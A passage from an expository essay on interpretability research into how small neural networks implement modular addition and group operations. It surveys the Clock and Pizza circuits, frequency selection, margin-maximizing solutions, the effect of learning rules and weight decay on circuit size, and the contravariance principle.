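Instead of multiplying sines and cosines, the Pizza averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210 degrees. Other pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30 degrees. Each answer has its own line, like a cut through a pizza, and doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer's position: 2 × 30 and 2 × 210 both come to 60 degrees. The network can double an angle *t* approximately by using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily:

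cos(2*t*) ≈ |cos *t*| − |sin *t*|

Turning the midpoint by 45 degrees first gives the sine in the same way. For 8 + 6 the result is about 63 degrees, close enough to 60 for 2 to get the highest logit. With *w* = 2π*k*/59, as before, the logit of an answer *c* is roughly

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The Clock's logit is the second factor alone. The Pizza works poorly when the first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is small. On the clock face, 4 and 10 lie opposite each other, as do 5 and 11, so both midpoints fall on the centre and the method can't distinguish 4 + 10 from 5 + 11. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite, so their midpoints fall close to the centre.

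Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. A Pizza network got 32.8 percent of the sums right with one circle left in place and 91.4 percent with three. A Clock network got them all right with three. The Pizza network also had three extra circles that suit the pairs the main ones handle badly, but these alone gave only 16.7 percent accuracy and hardly affected the answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early in training to handle those pairs and that weight decay later removed most of their influence.

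Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by changing the mix of constant and ordinary attention. Above a certain share of ordinary attention, the Clock replaced the Pizza, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. They suggest that extra width helps the neuron layers more than it helps attention. If so, networks use whichever method suits their components, as we would expect if resource efficiency determined the circuit. Confirming that would require comparing the weight norms of the two methods on both sides of the switching point.

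This boundary describes only a minority of the networks, though. Among the one-layer transformers, 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles clean enough to meet the researchers' criterion, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

### One family of circuits

*A Toy Model of Universality* extends the question from addition to groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members into a third, subject to a few conditions. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Mathematicians can represent each member by a matrix (a table of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two members. According to Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), networks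 look up the matrices for both inputs, multiply them, and give the highest logit to the answer whose matrix matches the product. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, with one set for each frequency.

Rearrangements of five objects have six basic sets of matrices, leaving aside a trivial one. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of them. The first only distinguishes even rearrangements from odd ones, and the network learned it after about 250 passes through the data. The second consists of 4 × 4 matrices and took about 50,000 passes. Keeping only these two sets in the logits lowered the test loss by 70 percent. Networks with other seeds and architectures used the same general method but differed in which sets they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the principles are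 the same everywhere but the particular circuits are somewhat arbitrary.

These sets of matrices differ in size, so there is no obvious reason why they should all need the same weight norm. In modular addition, however, all frequencies need the same norm when the modulus is prime. Doubling every number turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. A network could therefore reorder its number vectors and output weights to match the doubled numbers, and it would add just as well with the same weight norm. But each circle of frequency *k* would now have frequency 2*k*. With such a modulus, some multiplier turns any frequency into any other, so a run that uses frequency 14 can be as efficient as one that uses 35.

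### Which frequencies survive

A network's starting weights largely determine which of these equally good frequencies it learns. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 59. The vectors that represent the numbers start out random and contain a little of all 29 possible frequencies, but only three to five remain after training. For each of ten sets of starting vectors, they trained 50 networks with different weights elsewhere and different training examples. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. A frequency almost always survived when they made it much stronger than the others before training, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker.

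Networks that represented numbers with longer vectors kept more circles. Ding and colleagues compare this to an ecosystem in which more species survive when there is more food. They say the extra circles probably make a network more robust but less parameter-efficient. In their ablations, three circles were enough for a loss close to zero.

Although single frequencies cost the same, combinations don't. Suppose that every circle counts equally, so that each adds 1 to the right answer's logit. Modulo 59, the results are:

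| Frequencies | Right answer | Highest wrong answer | Lead per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.97 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 7 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.14 |
| All 29 | 29 | −0.5 | 1.02 |

A network that kept frequencies 1 and 2 would need much larger weights than one that kept 1 and 7 to achieve the same lead. This fits Varma and colleagues' suggestion that efficiency varies between seeds partly because of the frequencies used. Ding and colleagues found that some circles help each other grow during training while others compete, so training might favour good combinations. Comparing the leads of the surviving combinations with those of random ones could test this.

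### One algorithm behind the variants?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and other variants all follow one scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13.

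Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron responds most strongly to one number and less to others that lie near it on the circle. McCracken and colleagues call these numbers together an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and only the right answer produces a strong response at every frequency.

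In both Clock and Pizza networks, a first-layer neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* of the same frequency. Replacing these neurons with fitted waves left the network's accuracy intact in most settings. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

A further result of theirs helps to explain why the choice of frequencies can be left to chance. Let *n* be the modulus. If *m* randomly chosen frequencies count equally, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than *δm*, with a probability of at least *ρ*, whenever

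*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

For *n* = 113, *ρ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six random frequencies are usually enough. The number needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, as did the number of frequencies in the trained networks.

The doubling argument doesn't make all frequencies equivalent when the modulus is composite. Modulo 66, every architecture that McCracken and colleagues tried favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets. Networks sometimes used fewer neurons for these frequencies, which may explain the preference.

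The networks do share a scheme, but it is very general. It covers both the Clock and the Pizza, which handle opposite numbers differently, and it covers networks that use three frequencies as well as networks that use thirty. Networks that share the scheme may therefore use very different amounts of resources. McCracken and colleagues also cite Dashiell Stander and others, who studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions as those of Chughtai and colleagues. Stander's group found circuits based on cosets rather than matrix multiplication, so even the general method is disputed for that task.

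### The best network on paper

In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2024), Depen Morwani and colleagues derived the most efficient network for modular addition under certain assumptions. Their networks have one hidden layer of neurons that square their input, and each number has its own on/off input instead of a trainable vector. The margin is the smallest lead of the right answer over any wrong one across the whole table of sums. They proved that, for weights of a given overall size, the network with the largest margin has Fourier form, meaning that each neuron's weights follow waves of a single frequency and every possible frequency appears in some neuron.

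The table for modulo 59 shows why it helps to use all the frequencies. The wrong answers' logits average slightly less than zero whichever frequencies the network uses. The margin depends on the highest of these logits, which is lowest when the network uses all the frequencies equally, because every wrong answer's logit then equals the average.

The theorem defines a network's size as the sum of the cubes of its neurons' norms, while weight decay penalizes the sum of the squares. In these networks a neuron's output grows with the cube of its norm, so splitting one neuron's output equally between two leaves the sum of the cubes unchanged but raises the sum of the squares by 26 percent. Ordinary weight decay could therefore favour a network with fewer neurons, and perhaps fewer frequencies, than the theorem's optimum.

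Trained networks only partly match the prediction. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and on/off inputs learn all of the roughly *n*/2 possible frequencies. Adding trainable number vectors or more hidden layers reduced this to a handful. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network used 5 of the 56 possible frequencies modulo 113.

McCracken and colleagues do not know why this happens, but weight decay may explain it. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the output grows with the square of the weights, so splitting it between neurons does not increase the weight decay penalty. Trainable number vectors or another layer add a further multiplication, so the output grows with the cube of the weights and splitting it increases the penalty. If this is right, using only a handful of frequencies keeps the penalty lower in those architectures, and the networks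 did not simply fail to find the rest. This is only a conjecture, but it shows that we can't call a network suboptimal just because it differs from the optimum for a different architecture and norm.

### Changing only the learning rule

The evolved and trained skull networks differed in more than their learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rule while keeping the data, architecture and starting weights the same. They use "learning rule" to mean both the method that computes each neuron's learning signal and the optimizer that turns those signals into weight changes. Their main task was addition modulo 31, with 60 percent of the pairs used for training. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and most results are averages over three to ten seeds.

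They estimated how many neurons in the first hidden layer a circuit uses from *a*ⱼ, the norm of neuron *j*'s outgoing weights:

effective number of neurons = (Σ *a*ⱼ)² / Σ *a*ⱼ²

Four neurons with equal norms have an effective number of 4, while norms of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 16/6, or about 2.7. With the standard optimizer, Adam, the effective number was 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. The researchers then rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron, and the effective number rose to 254.

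| | Standard Adam | Equal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Share of neurons removable with test accuracy above 0.9 | 62% | 20% |
| Passes through the data needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

Learning subtraction from scratch took 1,410 passes. The first network's spare neurons account for about two-thirds of its advantage over the second on subtraction. But the second network kept more of its accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons at random. Which network uses its neurons better therefore depends on what happens after training.

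Seven other optimizers gave effective numbers of neurons between about 120 and 157. An eighth, Nero, which adjusts each neuron's learning signal separately, gave about 252. All of these networks used waves to add, and none used the Pizza. With four other learning rules, networks memorized the training sums but did not generalize within 15,000 passes. The learning rule therefore determined whether a network generalized and how many neurons it used, but not which algorithm it found.

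Sager and colleagues traced this effect to weight decay, which suggests that circuit size is not an accident of training. In their standard set-up, the optimizer adds weight decay to the gradient and then rescales the two together, so decay dominates in neurons with weak learning signals and drives their weights towards zero. Adjusting only the decay for each neuron, with the gradients unchanged, also gave an effective number of about 254. When they equalized the signals but kept each neuron's ratio of signal to decay, the circuit stayed small. The learning rule therefore affected circuit size by changing how heavily training penalized each neuron.

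The circuit's size also doesn't depend much on its history. When the researchers took a network that had already generalized and switched it to equal signals, its effective number rose from about 154 to more than 243 within 300 passes. Switching in the other direction shrank the circuit, though more slowly.

The two circuits are almost equally efficient in terms of weight norm. The standard network had a mean margin of 5.02 at a norm of 26.10, and the other had 5.15 at 26.65. Three layers of weights multiply together, so each margin is divided by the cube of the norm, which puts the second network only about 4 percent behind. When two circuits are this close in efficiency, a small change in the weight penalty can determine which one a network learns.

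The effective number doesn't measure how many neurons a circuit needs. It was about 238 for the network trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, yet the researchers could prune that network to 77 neurons at 95 percent accuracy. They could prune the network trained with standard Adam to 70.

Unused neurons were clearly wasteful in one language model with 30 million parameters. Sager and colleagues trained it using Adam with the coupled form of weight decay, and 24 percent of the neurons they examined were nearly unused. Balancing the decay for each neuron reduced this to 1.3 percent and also lowered the loss on held-out text, so the same architecture could do better with those neurons in use. AdamW largely avoided the problem, leaving only 0.9 percent unused.

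### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Modular addition may exaggerate how much circuits vary, because it is such an easy task. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) propose that the harder a task is, the smaller the set of systems that can do it. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, many networks can tell two simple shapes apart, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. They acknowledge that this makes the principle true by definition, since the solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B. They conclude that two systems that succeed at a hard task probably work in similar ways.

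Cao and Yamins take their main evidence from vision. Networks trained only to label photographs predict the activity of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain, and they do so better than untrained networks and earlier models. Evolution and engineering seem to have arrived at similar solutions independently. Cao and Yamins also cite a study in which networks trained on less varied images generalized poorly and had features that matched the brain less well.

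A smaller set of solutions isn't necessarily more uniform. If the solutions to an easy task are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and those to a harder task are only 0 and 10, two solutions to the harder task picked at random are further apart on average. The definition also ranks two tasks only when one's solutions are a subset of the other's, so we can't use it to say whether addition modulo 113 is harder than combining rearrangements. Even if networks converge on a solution to a hard task, that solution isn't necessarily efficient. Cao and Yamins don't claim that optimized systems are optimal, and they warn that a trait can persist across species because of its history rather than because the task requires it.

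They add that a simple task can also be constraining if the network is only just large enough to do it, which suggests that spare capacity is one source of variety. Zhong and colleagues' results fit this idea, since fewer of their transformers formed clean circles when they had more layers. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports a similar pattern in small networks trained on logic problems, where larger hidden layers led to significantly more circuits that could do the same job. In the same experiments, training methods that encourage sparse connections were only weakly associated with having a single circuit.

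The results on task difficulty are harder to interpret. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway, which looks like less variety, but they also had more redundant circuits, which looks like more. These experiments also counted alternative circuits within a single network, whereas the contravariance principle is about differences between networks.
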